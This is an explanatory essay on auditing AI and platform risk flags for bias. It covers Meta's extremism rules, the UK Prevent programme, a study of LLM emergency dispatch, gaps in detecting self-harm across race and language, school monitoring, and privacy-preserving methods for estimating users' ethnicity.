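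In a March 2024 advisory opinion, the board called for an end to this blanket rule. It recommended removing such a post only if it broke another rule, such as the one against glorifying violence, or contained any of three signs of violence. The signs were a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry one, and a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Meta accepted this in July 2024, saying its own early tests suggested that the narrower rule would still catch the most harmful posts without restricting speech too much.

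Chatbot providers can use the same approach. The board asked Meta to look for another sign of violence alongside the word, not to ignore the word. It also asked Meta to publish performance figures for its dangerous-organisation classifiers that can be compared across languages. BSR's report lacked such figures.

### Whose names are on the lists

A list of banned organisations can cause some religious or ethnic groups to be flagged more than others, even if the software applies it perfectly. In 2021 *The Intercept* published a leaked copy of Meta's list, which named more than 4,000 people and groups. The terrorists in its strictest tier were overwhelmingly from the Middle East and South Asia. Most of the American anti-government militias were in the most lenient tier, which left users much freer to discuss them. Meta said it kept the list secret to stop dangerous groups from getting around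 it.

Some of that difference may reflect real differences in violence, and American companies have to consider American sanctions. But ordinary people can't always avoid a designated group. BSR noted that Hamas governed Gaza and that some Palestinian political candidates had ties to designated organisations, so Palestinians were more likely to break Meta's rule simply by discussing their own politics. The rule also carried severe penalties, so mistakes did them more harm.

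The technology industry's shared database has a similar history. Members of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, founded by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, use it to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. At first, members could generally add material only if it came from a group on the United Nations sanctions list, which covers al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates but no white supremacist groups. The forum made exceptions for material from certain attacks, including the one in Christchurch. In 2021 it decided to add attackers' manifestos and other material, partly to correct this imbalance.

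A match with the database shows that a user has a particular file, but not why they have it. If most of the files come from Islamist groups, people who study or report on those groups will get more matches than people who study or report on neo-Nazis. An auditor should therefore count the database's entries by ideology and also check whether the matches are accurate.

When Meta relaxed much of its moderation in January 2025, it announced that its software would stop searching for less serious violations and concentrate on serious ones, including terrorism. The software therefore continued to enforce extremism rules without waiting for a complaint.

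### An abandoned bag and a man by a monument

AI models can react to signs of religion even when nobody gives them a list. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of invented emergency calls to 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models had to assign each call one of five priority levels, ranging from no need for a police officer to an immediate danger that needs specialists.

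The researchers wrote 15 matched pairs of calls, five each for religion, race and gender. In the religion pairs, one version gave a person a Muslim name or a turban, hijab or kufi cap, while the other gave no sign of religion. The race pairs described a suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race, and the gender pairs compared a woman with a man. They ran both versions 30 times per model, in English and in Mandarin, producing 19,800 outputs.

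Signs of Muslim identity had the largest effect, changing priority by an average of 0.193 levels, compared with 0.117 for gender and 0.082 for race. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so they don't measure whether the models treated a group more harshly.

Nearly all of the effect came from ambiguous calls. The average change was 0.015 levels in the six scenarios with violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, and 0.207 levels in the other nine. Of the 330 combinations of model, scenario and language, 34 had a change of at least half a level, and all 34 involved an ambiguous call.

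The direction varied from call to call:

| Call | Sign added or changed | Change in English | Change in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| Man with a backpack loiters near a monument | Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |
| Man follows the caller home | Black | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |
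| Stranger follows the caller home | Woman instead of man | +0.267 | +0.368 |

If every changed call moved by one level, an increase of 0.385 would mean that about 39 more calls in 100 moved up in priority than down. Nine of the 11 models gave the abandoned bag a higher priority in English when its owner appeared to be Muslim. A few models accounted for most of the drop in priority for the man near the monument. Claude lowered it by 1.667 levels in English and by two levels in Mandarin, and DeepSeek lowered it by 1.533 levels in Mandarin.

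An auditor who averaged the two backpack calls in English would get an increase of only 0.076 and might conclude that religion hardly mattered. The drop is also a concern. If the man by the monument is dangerous, the police may arrive late because he looks Muslim. Guey and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected some models' responses to race. Something similar could explain the drop for religion, but their data aren't enough to tell whether it does.

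The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of religious bias. The comparison version has no religion, so it is unclear whether a cross or a kippah would have had the same effect. A turban can also suggest that the wearer is Sikh. The 30 runs of each call reused ten pairs of opening and closing phrases at a setting that removes most randomness, so the significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results.

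The finding about ambiguity is better supported, because it appears across all the models and in both languages. It matters for AI providers because most conversations that reach a reviewer are ambiguous, and OpenAI's looser test for police referrals probably brings in more ambiguous conversations. A provider that tests only explicit threats could easily miss most of the bias and conclude there is none.

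### Who gets referred to Prevent

The UK has flagged people for extremism, and debated the practice, for more than 20 years. Its Prevent programme is meant to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Since 2015, schools, hospitals, councils and other public bodies have had a legal duty to help, which includes reporting people they think are at risk. Police officers assess each referral and may pass it to Channel, a local panel that offers support such as mentoring.

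STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports the latest Home Office figures, published in August 2026, for England and Wales in the year to September 2025. Prevent received a record 10,293 referrals, 39% more than the year before. Of these, 2,103 (20%) concerned extreme right-wing ideology, 860 (8%) Islamist extremism and 32 (0.3%) left-wing extremism. More than half (56%) involved no identified ideology.

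In the year to March 2016, by contrast, 65% of referrals concerned Islamist extremism, according to the Islamic Human Rights Commission's *Government statistics highlight hidden purpose of Prevent “anti-terror” programme* (2017). The Home Office has since changed its categories, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a change in wording can't explain most of such a large fall.

The figures for ethnicity are newer and have large gaps:

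| Recorded ethnicity | Referrals | Adopted as Channel cases | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,600 | 835 | 23% |
| Asian | 949 | 159 | 17% |
| Black | 401 | 59 | 15% |
| Other | 365 | 47 | 13% |
| Not recorded | 4,978 | 710 | 14% |

In the 2021 census, about 82% of people in England and Wales were white, 9% Asian and 4% Black. Among referrals with a recorded ethnicity, Asian and Black people therefore appear more than twice as often per head as white people. Age explains part of this, because many referrals concern children, who are more ethnically diverse than adults.

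The share of referrals that panels adopt works a little like precision. If panels adopt a smaller share of the Asian and Black people referred to them, teachers and police officers may be referring those people on weaker grounds. The differences from the white rate are too large to be due to chance. Panels also adopted a smaller share of Islamist referrals (26%) than right-wing ones (34%), and 7% of those with no ideology, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025), which covers the year to March 2025.

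This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because nearly half of the referrals have no recorded ethnicity, which is enough to reverse the order. A referral that led to no further action also wasn't necessarily a mistake. The Home Office uses "no further action" for both people who are too dangerous for Prevent and people who showed no sign of radicalisation. An AI provider would make the same error if it recorded a flag as wrong whenever the support team closed the case, even if the team closed it because the police took over.

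Nobody can do even this limited check for religion, because the published figures don't include it. If everyone referred over Islamist extremism were Muslim, they alone would make up 8% of referrals, while Muslims make up 6.5% of the population. But the religion of the other 92% is unknown. Rights & Security International's *New Prevent data is clearer* argues that data on race and religion are essential to find out whether referrers single out Muslims and children of colour. The government seemed to agree in 2011, when it promised to monitor both. Leigh Day's *Police have failed to record information about race or ethnicity* quotes that promise and says that ethnicity is missing for more than 33,000 people.

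Critics also object to how Prevent referrals begin. In evidence to Parliament, Rights & Security International said that a referrer can act on mere suspicion and that the programme prompts referrers to consider a person's religion and race. Prevent Watch, which campaigns against the programme, says that ticking any box on the referral form can justify a referral, and that the recorded type of extremism is the referrer's subjective judgment. If so, the ideology figures partly reflect referrers' expectations.

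The youngest cases support this criticism. Hyphen's *Babies and toddlers referred to counter-terror scheme Prevent hundreds of times* (2025) reports 86 referrals of children under two between 2016–17 and 2023–24, 59 of them over "Islamist" concerns. A baby has no ideology, so the concern must have been about the adults nearby. Some of these children may well have needed protection, but the record attaches the suspicion to the child. Similarly, a chatbot account could be flagged because its owner asked about a brother's new friends. Police made most of the referrals of young children, according to Cumiskey's *Sadiq Khan urged to probe Met referrals of babies to Prevent* (2026), so untrained teachers can't be the main explanation.

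Defenders of Prevent think it pays too little attention to Islamism. The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* (2026) cites William Shawcross, who reviewed the programme for the government, as saying that Islamist cases made up 80% of counter-terrorism police investigations but only 22% of Prevent referrals. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) calls Islamist terrorism the primary terrorist threat in the UK. It adds that a referral doesn't create a criminal record and that Channel support is voluntary.

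So some people compare referrals with the population and conclude that Muslims are referred too often, while others compare them with investigations and conclude that Islamists are referred too rarely. Both could be right, if schools and police refer many harmless Muslims and still miss dangerous Islamists. Neither comparison gives a reliable base rate, because the number of investigations depends partly on where the police look, and an adult plotting an attack is very different from a 13-year-old who has watched some videos.

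It is also hard to say whether Prevent works. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found evidence that Channel helps those who receive support, but it couldn't assess value for money in the usual way because it is so hard to prove that terrorism has been prevented. It warned that a growing number of borderline cases increases the risk of inconsistent decisions between areas, and asked for a common view of the threshold. A commission reported in GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says* said that more than 90% of the 58,000 people referred since 2015 raised no counter-terrorism concern, and that there is no evidence that radicalisation predicts who will become a terrorist.

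Prevent has also missed people because it focused on ideology. Officials received three referrals about Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. They closed his case each time because they saw no clear evidence of an extremist ideology. A system that treats belief as the main sign of danger will wrongly flag believers and can also dismiss violent people without a clear ideology.

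### When the official definition changes

A change of government can change which opinions are treated as ordinary and which as warning signs. Conservatives had reason to worry about this in June 2025, when *The Telegraph* reported on an online training course for Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation programme. The course listed "cultural nationalism" among extreme right-wing ideologies and described it as the belief that mass migration and a lack of integration threaten Western culture. Many voters and several members of Parliament hold some version of that view.

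In January 2023, an FBI office in Virginia circulated a memo linking "radical-traditionalist" Catholics with violent racists. The FBI withdrew it after it leaked, and the Justice Department's inspector general later found poor analysis but no malicious intent. In September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that listed common threads behind political violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. Within three years, American officials had treated both conservative Catholics and critics of Christianity as possible sources of danger.

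The memorandum concerns violence, and officials could limit its use to people who commit or plan violence. The danger is that a company turns such a list into training data. A classifier that learns "anti-capitalism" as a feature of terrorism can't distinguish an arsonist from someone who studies Marx unless the training examples make that difference clear.

A legal statement can become a crime when a government bans the group it supports. The UK banned Palestine Action, a protest group that had damaged military aircraft, in July 2025. From then on, inviting others to support it was a terrorism offence. By the end of the year, police had arrested more than 2,000 people, most of them for holding up signs, and opponents had taken the ban to court. If a user praised the group in June and again in August, only the August message could be a crime, and only in the UK.

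A provider must follow the law, but it can keep a legal designation separate from a prediction of violence. It should record which definition produced each flag and when that definition took effect, and it shouldn't apply a new ban to old messages. When it reruns its matched texts after a definition changes, it should include beliefs from across the political spectrum. If the software flags "Christians must resist this government" but not "workers must resist this government", the provider should require an explanation.

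### Separating belief from preparation

Many of these problems arise when a system treats a belief as weak evidence of a plan. An auditor can check for this by sampling flagged conversations and having reviewers assess what each one contains, first with the names of religions, parties and ethnic groups hidden where possible, and then with the full text. If a case looks more serious only after reviewers learn the user's religion, the auditor has found a likely proxy.

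| What the conversation shows | Example | What the auditor should check | Response if nothing else is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | "God's law stands above the state's" | Does the system flag equally strong beliefs from other religions and parties? | No flag |
| Sympathy | Grief for a dead fighter, or praise for an armed group | Do reviewers separate mourning, political support and praise for killing? | No police referral for sympathy alone; support if the user seems to be in trouble |
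| Intent | "I'm going to make them pay on Friday" | Has someone who knows the dialect ruled out a joke, a quotation or an idiom? | Prompt human review, and a police referral if the threat is credible and imminent |
| Preparation | Asking when a particular building is empty and how to get a weapon inside | Would the same steps look dangerous if the user had no known beliefs? | Urgent investigation, whatever the ideology |

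These categories aren't stages that everybody passes through. Rudakubana's case shows why a reviewer shouldn't need to find a belief before taking intent or preparation seriously. Sympathy is the hardest category to judge, because praise for a massacre can be an early warning and, in some countries, a crime. A provider may review such an account more closely or refuse help with propaganda, but it should apply the same rule to someone who praises the Christchurch gunman as to someone who praises Islamic State.

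This check would find little against the student with the essay on an armed Islamist group. His sermon is at most evidence of belief, and his questions about recruitment don't even show sympathy. The sentence about burning down the landlord's building could express intent, so a reviewer should read it, but the student hasn't asked for petrol or found out when the landlord is home.

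## Checking self-harm flags for people they miss

The main concern with self-harm flags is the people they miss, who may be disproportionately from certain ethnic or language groups. A system learns to recognise despair from examples, and if most of them come from one group, it may overlook people who express despair differently. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tests emotional-support chatbots with indirect phrases that people in Mexico use, such as "ya no le veo sentido" (roughly, "I don't see the point any more"). In one scenario, a 35-year-old woman insists that she is fine, just a little tired, but mentions in passing that she hasn't eaten for three days, has given away her cat and has cancelled her therapy. A filter that only looks for words like "suicide" would not flag these statements.

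### Depression in Black and white users' posts

Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, looked for this problem on Facebook. They studied 868 Americans, half Black and half white, with similar ages and the same mix of men and women in each group. Participants answered a standard depression questionnaire and shared their status updates.

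Among white participants, those with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use didn't change with depression. Five kinds of negative language, including words about being worthless or not belonging, also rose with depression only in white participants.

The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from each group's posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

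| | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on white users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best result, a correlation of 0.39, is modest. It explains about 15% of the variation in white users' scores, while a correlation of 0.13 explains less than 2%.

Training the model on the group it misses made no difference here. The model trained on Black users' posts did no better on other Black users than the model trained on white users' posts, and it did better on white users than on Black ones. Rai told Penn Today, a university news site, that a model might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' language, or that stigma might keep signs of depression out of their posts.

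De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, favours an explanation like the second. Facebook posts are public, and people who expect prejudice may save such feelings for more private settings. If so, the gap could be smaller in conversations with a chatbot, which most people treat as private. The models were also much simpler than today's, and they predicted depression, not suicidal intent. The study gives providers good reason to check for a gap, but they can't reliably estimate its size from these results.

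### Suicide prediction from health records

Yates Coley and colleagues found a larger gap in a 2021 study, described in Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021). Using records of nearly 14 million outpatient mental health visits to seven American health systems, they trained two models on half of the patients and tested them on the other half. The models predicted suicide within 90 days of a visit from diagnoses, prescriptions, earlier suicide attempts and answers to a depression questionnaire.

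If a clinic had followed up on the 10% of visits that the simpler model rated riskiest, it would have caught 62% of the visits by white patients that preceded a suicide, but only 10% of those by Black patients. That 10% is about what the clinic would have caught by choosing one visit in ten at random. For patients with no recorded race or ethnicity, it would have caught 28% using the model.

The estimate for Black patients is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 23%. Only 65 visits by Black patients in the whole dataset preceded a suicide, and about half of those would have been in the test data. But the interval for white patients runs from 59% to 65%, so chance can't explain the gap.

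Different base rates may explain part of the gap. Suicide followed 2.65 of every 10,000 visits by white patients and 0.56 of every 10,000 by Black patients, and a single threshold tends to catch fewer cases in a group where suicide is rarer. Base rates can't be the whole explanation, because the rate for Hispanic patients was also low, at 1.18, and the models worked well for them. The institute suggests that Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients have less access to mental health care and get fewer diagnoses, which leaves the models with less information. Coroners may also record some of these patients' suicides as accidents. In that case, the true rates are higher than the recorded ones, and the models learned from faulty labels.

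Other health models have shown no such gap. Kaiser Permanente audited the model it uses in Washington to predict suicide attempts and found no racial or ethnic disparity. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* covered about two million visits and also found similar performance across racial and ethnic groups. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that its own system has or lacks the gap.

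Miss rates are hard to check for groups with few cases in the test data. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models caught none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, but one test set contained only one such patient and another contained twelve. With twelve, each patient moves the miss rate by about eight percentage points. Some groups don't appear in the data at all. According to *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population*, the data used to validate one earlier model covered 77,973 patients, with no American Indians or Alaska Natives reported among them.

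### Current language models in English and other languages

Most current models recognise a crisis in English. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm in which clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. The median model met 82.5% of the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, the best met 93.3%, and the weakest, Llama 4 Maverick, met 20.2%.

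In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a particular crisis service. Most of these replies still pointed to some human help, but 18% pointed to none. An audit that checks only whether the system recognised the crisis would record all of these users as caught.

The results are more worrying in other languages. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate the severity of depression in social media posts, in English and in Chinese translation. GPT-4o underrated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. Under McNemar's test, splits this uneven would almost never arise by chance.

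The shift was largest for moderate and severe depression, where a miss matters most. It barely showed in GPT-4o's overall accuracy, which was 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese, because in English the model more often made the opposite mistake and rated posts too severe. The real gap could be wider, because the Chinese posts were translated from English. Xu and Hu cite research suggesting that Chinese and other East Asian patients more often describe distress through physical symptoms, which a translated post wouldn't capture.

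In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, Ma, El Hachem and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from Lebanon's national suicide helpline. They tried to identify callers who had thought about a method, had some intention to act or had a plan. The callers speak Levantine Arabic, a group of spoken dialects that differ from the standard written language.

A large model built for Arabic found none of the 18 high-risk calls in the test set before any training on such calls, and 12 after training. A different model, trained on English translations of the same calls, found 16. The difference between the trained models is only four calls, and it could come from the models instead of the language. The Arabic model's failure before training is more important for a provider, because an audit that counted only false positives would miss it.

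Translation can also make detection less accurate. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested seven older models on posts in six languages, then on the same posts after software had translated them into English and back. Scores generally fell. On Portuguese posts about suicidal thoughts, GPT-4o dropped from 0.94 to 0.87 on a measure that combines misses and wrong flags, where 1 is perfect. Translating posts twice probably loses more than the single translation in the Lebanese study. A provider that translates messages before scoring them should compare the results with scores on the originals.

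One test conversation per language isn't enough. When Chacón Sartori ran identical scenarios five times in Mexican Spanish, even the steadiest of three leading models scored anywhere from 2 to 10 out of 10 on one measure of crisis handling. A provider that compared a single run in Spanish with a single run in English could find a large gap in either direction by chance. Chacón Sartori also checks whether the chatbot offers a local service. A correct flag does very little for a Mexican user if the chatbot then gives them the American number, 988.

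How well current systems recognise suicidal messages in African American English is still unclear.

### When users say who they are

Telling a model the user's identity makes little difference to whether it recognises suicide risk. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added a sentence such as "I'm Black", "I'm Muslim" or "I'm White" to the start of 1,154 suicidal posts and had six models reply to every version. For each model, the rates of recognising the risk and of offering crisis resources differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The models differed far more from one another, with Phi-4-mini recognising the risk in about half of its replies and Gemini 3.8 Flash in at least 96%.

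This is good news about stated identity, but it can't rule out the problem Rai and colleagues found, because the added sentence changed who was speaking but not how the distress was described. Goel and colleagues also kept only posts in which a language model had twice detected suicidal thoughts. That gave them a clean sample but probably removed the posts that language models tend to overlook.

To find those, an auditor needs messages that members of each group wrote in their own way, and clinicians need to check that the messages are equally serious. These messages won't be matched pairs, so the auditor needs more of them. If the system misses 20 of 100 messages from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the p-value is about 0.002. If it misses 4 of 20 and 8 of 20, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

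Goel and colleagues did find a difference in how models explained the distress. Gemini attributed it to the user's identity in 14% of replies to self-described immigrants in one set of posts and 34% in the other. For Muslim users, no model did this in more than 1.6% of replies. In one case, a model replaced a user's money worries with worries about "your immigration status". If a provider gave human reviewers a model's summary of a flagged chat, an invented motive like this could mislead them.

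Results for eating disorders were less even. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) collected 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum, many of them indirect requests for help losing weight. They put each question to three open models, both on its own and with 16 short user profiles that varied race, gender and body mass index (weight relative to height). Another model, Claude, scored the replies for safety from 0 to 100.

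| Comparison | Difference in safety score |
|---|---|
| White profiles over Black or Asian ones | Generally under 5 points |
| Female profiles over male ones | Generally under 5 points |
| Low body mass index over high | About 15 points for two models, 25 for the third |
| Black profiles over Asian ones | No significant difference |

The researchers think the models rely on a stereotype of the typical patient as a thin white woman. The race gap is small but has the same direction in all three models. The body size gap is harder to interpret because trying to lose weight is more dangerous for someone already very thin, so some extra caution is reasonable. But people with larger bodies also develop eating disorders, and 70% of the profiles contained an explicit sign of one.

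Another weakness is that Claude saw the user's profile when it graded each reply, so its standards might have shifted with the user's race or size. A clinician checked Claude's grades only for questions without profiles. On those questions, Claude rated replies as safer than the clinician did more than twice as often as it rated them riskier.

The studies used different models and measures, but ambiguity is one plausible reason race mattered here and hardly at all for suicidal posts. A person who writes about wanting to die has stated the risk, while someone who asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month may or may not be ill, and the model has to infer this from other information about them. The emergency calls in the dispatch experiment showed the same pattern, so an audit of self-harm flags needs to include ambiguous messages as well as explicit ones.

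### What school monitoring shows

For years, American schools have scanned children's writing for signs of self-harm. In *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, Bryan and Lurye (2025) report that about 1,500 school districts use Gaggle, which monitors the school accounts of some six million students. When its software flags worrying text, the company's reviewers read it and alert the school if they think it might be serious. In an emergency they phone the school, and if nobody answers, they may ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe.

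In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, set off an alert within a year. At the district's arts school, about one in four did. Arts students may be in more distress, but they presumably also write more stories and poems. The school called in one girl over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 about homework. These mistakes had already passed a human check, because Gaggle's reviewers look at the text before the school does. The total covers every kind of alert, including one for supposed nudity in a photography class, so the share that did deserve attention, about a third, isn't the precision for self-harm.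 A precision of one third would be high for a rare danger.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, roughly one for every seven alerts. Some of the children hospitalised may have been in great danger. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children who go through an involuntary examination remember it as traumatic rather than helpful.

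Counsellors say the alerts help them reach students who would otherwise struggle alone, and officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Gaggle says it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital rights group, criticises that figure because the company designed the measure itself. No independent research shows that such monitoring reduces suicides. It is also unclear how many suicidal students the software misses, or whether it misses more in some ethnic groups. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies usually don't disclose their accuracy figures.

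There is better evidence that the same alert can harm some students more than others. In the Vancouver records, at least six students were potentially outed to staff after writing about being gay or transgender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle.

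LGBTQ students have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts, so an accurate system will flag a larger share of them. A call home may then out students who had good reason to hide their identity from their parents. OpenAI's notices to parents don't include the conversation, which reduces this risk, but a parent who learns that a child is in distress will naturally ask why.

### When catching more people does harm

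Suppose a provider has two groups of users, A and B, with 100,000 people in each. In each group, 150 people are at risk of suicide, which matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for a given week. The provider's system wrongly flags 0.2% of the users who aren't at risk in both groups, but it misses 20% of the people at risk in group A and 40% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 120 | 90 |
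| At risk and missed | 30 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | about 200 | about 200 |
| Flag rate | 0.32% | 0.29% |
| Precision | 37.5% | 31% |

Twice as many people in B go without help. An audit of false positives would not reveal this, and the flag rates are so close that few people would investigate.

The provider could lower the threshold for B until the system catches 120 people there too. Suppose this also raises the number of wrong flags in B from 200 to 600. The change then adds about 13 wrong flags for each additional person the system finds.

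If a flag only displays a helpline number, the change is easy to defend. Some of the 400 people will be puzzled or annoyed, but 30 more people in danger will see where to get help. Still, a user who mentions grief and gets a helpline number in reply may not mention it again.

If a flag sends the police, the provider has to weigh 400 needless visits against 30 useful ones. If a useful visit does 20 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the visits do 600 units of good and 400 of harm, and the lower threshold is still justified. But if members of B have more to fear from the police, perhaps because of their immigration status, a needless visit might do them twice as much harm. The harm would then rise to 800 units, and the lower threshold would do more harm than good. Visits to people who are at risk may also go worse in B, which would further weaken the case for the lower threshold.

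Notifying parents raises the same question about family that involving the police raises about the police. The provider can't answer it from the miss rate alone, and it can't assume that a wrong flag does equal harm in every group. It should ask people from the groups concerned, and crisis workers who know them, how each response would affect those groups.

Harsh responses can also cause the provider to miss some of the cases it was trying to catch. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them, and a girl in Oklahoma stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. If 40 of the 150 people at risk in group B stopped confiding in the chatbot because they feared a police visit, the improved system could detect only the other 110. It would flag 88 of them, two fewer than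 before the change. The measured miss rate would still be 20%, because people who have stopped writing about suicide don't appear in the provider's data.

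## Estimating users' traits for an audit

The comparisons between groups A and B assume that the provider knows who belongs to which group, but a chatbot provider usually doesn't. It can run matched texts through its classifier without knowing anything about its users. To find out whether Muslims lose their accounts more often than Christians, though, it needs some idea of which users are Muslim and which are Christian.

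Data on users' protected traits is dangerous to hold. A list of users by religion, for example, could leak, a court could demand it, or an employee could use it for something other than the audit. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe how the professional network LinkedIn checks its software for ethnic bias. They warn that these harms fall hardest on the people an audit should protect, but also that a company won't find ethnic bias if it never measures it.

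A provider can get group labels in several ways, and they differ in what they leave for a thief or a court to take.

| Source of the label | What someone could steal or demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stored with the account | The trait of everyone who answered | Few people answer |
| Answers split among outsiders | Nothing usable, unless all the outsiders combine their pieces | Few flagged users in the sample |
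| Estimates from names and addresses | A probability for each user, if the provider stores it | Many wrong labels, and no estimate of religion |
| Language or dialect of the chats | The label, if the provider stores it, and the chats themselves | One language can cover several ethnic groups and religions |

### Asking the users

Self-reports are the best source of data on users' traits, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) calls them the gold standard for race and ethnicity. But few people provide them. LinkedIn invites its American members to state their ethnicity, and the roughly 6% who have done so may differ from those who haven't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and identified the direction of the bias, but couldn't reliably estimate its size.

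Risk flags make it even harder to learn users' traits by asking them. A user who worries that the company may report him to the police has good reason not to tell it that he is Muslim, and a user whose account it has closed may never see the question.

An outside survey can ease the first worry. Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes one for Instagram users in the United States. A notice in the app sent volunteers to a survey company, which asked for their race or ethnicity and knew each person only by a random number. Meta could match each number to an account but never saw the answers. The survey company then split every answer into pieces and shared them among outside institutions, including three universities.

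The survey company splits each answer into three numbers that add up to it and sends one to each university. For example, if 1 means that a user is Black and 0 means any other answer, the company could split a 1 into 417, −903 and 487. No university can work out the answer from its own number. But if each university adds up its numbers for all users, and somebody adds the three totals, the result is the number of Black users.

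To learn how many of those users a classifier flagged, Meta sends the universities its encrypted results under the same random numbers. The universities calculate with their pieces and return a single sum. They also add a little random noise, a protection called differential privacy, so that nobody can tell from the sum whether it includes a particular person. Meta's announcement came before any results.

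An AI provider could use the same design, but it would need a large survey because flags are rare. Suppose the system flags 0.1% of group A and 0.2% of group B, and B makes up a tenth of users. A random sample of 100,000 people would contain about 90 flagged users from A and 20 from B, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of B's flag rate to A's would run from about 1.2 to 3.2. A sample of 10,000 would contain about nine flagged users from A and two from B, too few to estimate the ratio with any useful precision.

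The provider can instead survey flagged users and others separately, which gives a more precise estimate than the random sample. Suppose 2,000 flagged users and 2,000 others answer. About 18% of the flagged users belong to B, compared with 10% of the others. Dividing the odds for the flagged users (18 to 82) by the odds for the others (10 to 90) gives 1.98, very close to the true ratio of 2, with an interval from about 1.6 to 2.4. Epidemiologists study rare diseases this way. The method exposes the traits of 4,000 people instead of 100,000, but it still fails if flagged members of B are less willing to answer than flagged members of A.

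### Estimating ethnicity from names and addresses

American companies that lack answers often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which estimates ethnicity from a surname and an address. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*, set out the mathematics. Census tables show how people with a given surname divide among ethnic groups, and what share of each group lives in a given area. Bayes' rule combines the two:

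Pr(group | surname, area) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(area | group) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

Here is the calculation for one person, with made-up figures and three groups instead of the usual six:

| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of the whole group that lives in this area | 0.002% | 0.020% | 0.004% |
| Product (60 × 0.002, and so on) | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
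| Estimate (product divided by 0.84) | 14.3% | 83.3% | 2.4% |

The surname alone suggests that the person is white, but the address makes it much more likely that they are Black. If LinkedIn's software wrongly flags the person, LinkedIn divides the error among the groups instead of labelling the person as Black. The flag counts as 0.833 of a wrong flag for Black members, 0.143 for white members and 0.024 for the rest.

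The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. Badrinarayanan and colleagues point out that this is false for Asian Americans named Kim, who are more common in the Koreatown of Los Angeles than elsewhere. The estimates are also reportedly worse for younger people. The six categories are broad, with one for all Asians and Pacific Islanders.

A chatbot provider may also not know the surname or address of many users. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) explains that ChatGPT can remember a name that comes up in conversation, and that a rival chatbot, Pi, asks every user for a first name. LinkedIn compared its estimates with members' own answers and found that adding first names did not meaningfully improve the estimates. Leaving out the address slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, which are often the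 ones an auditor most wants to check.

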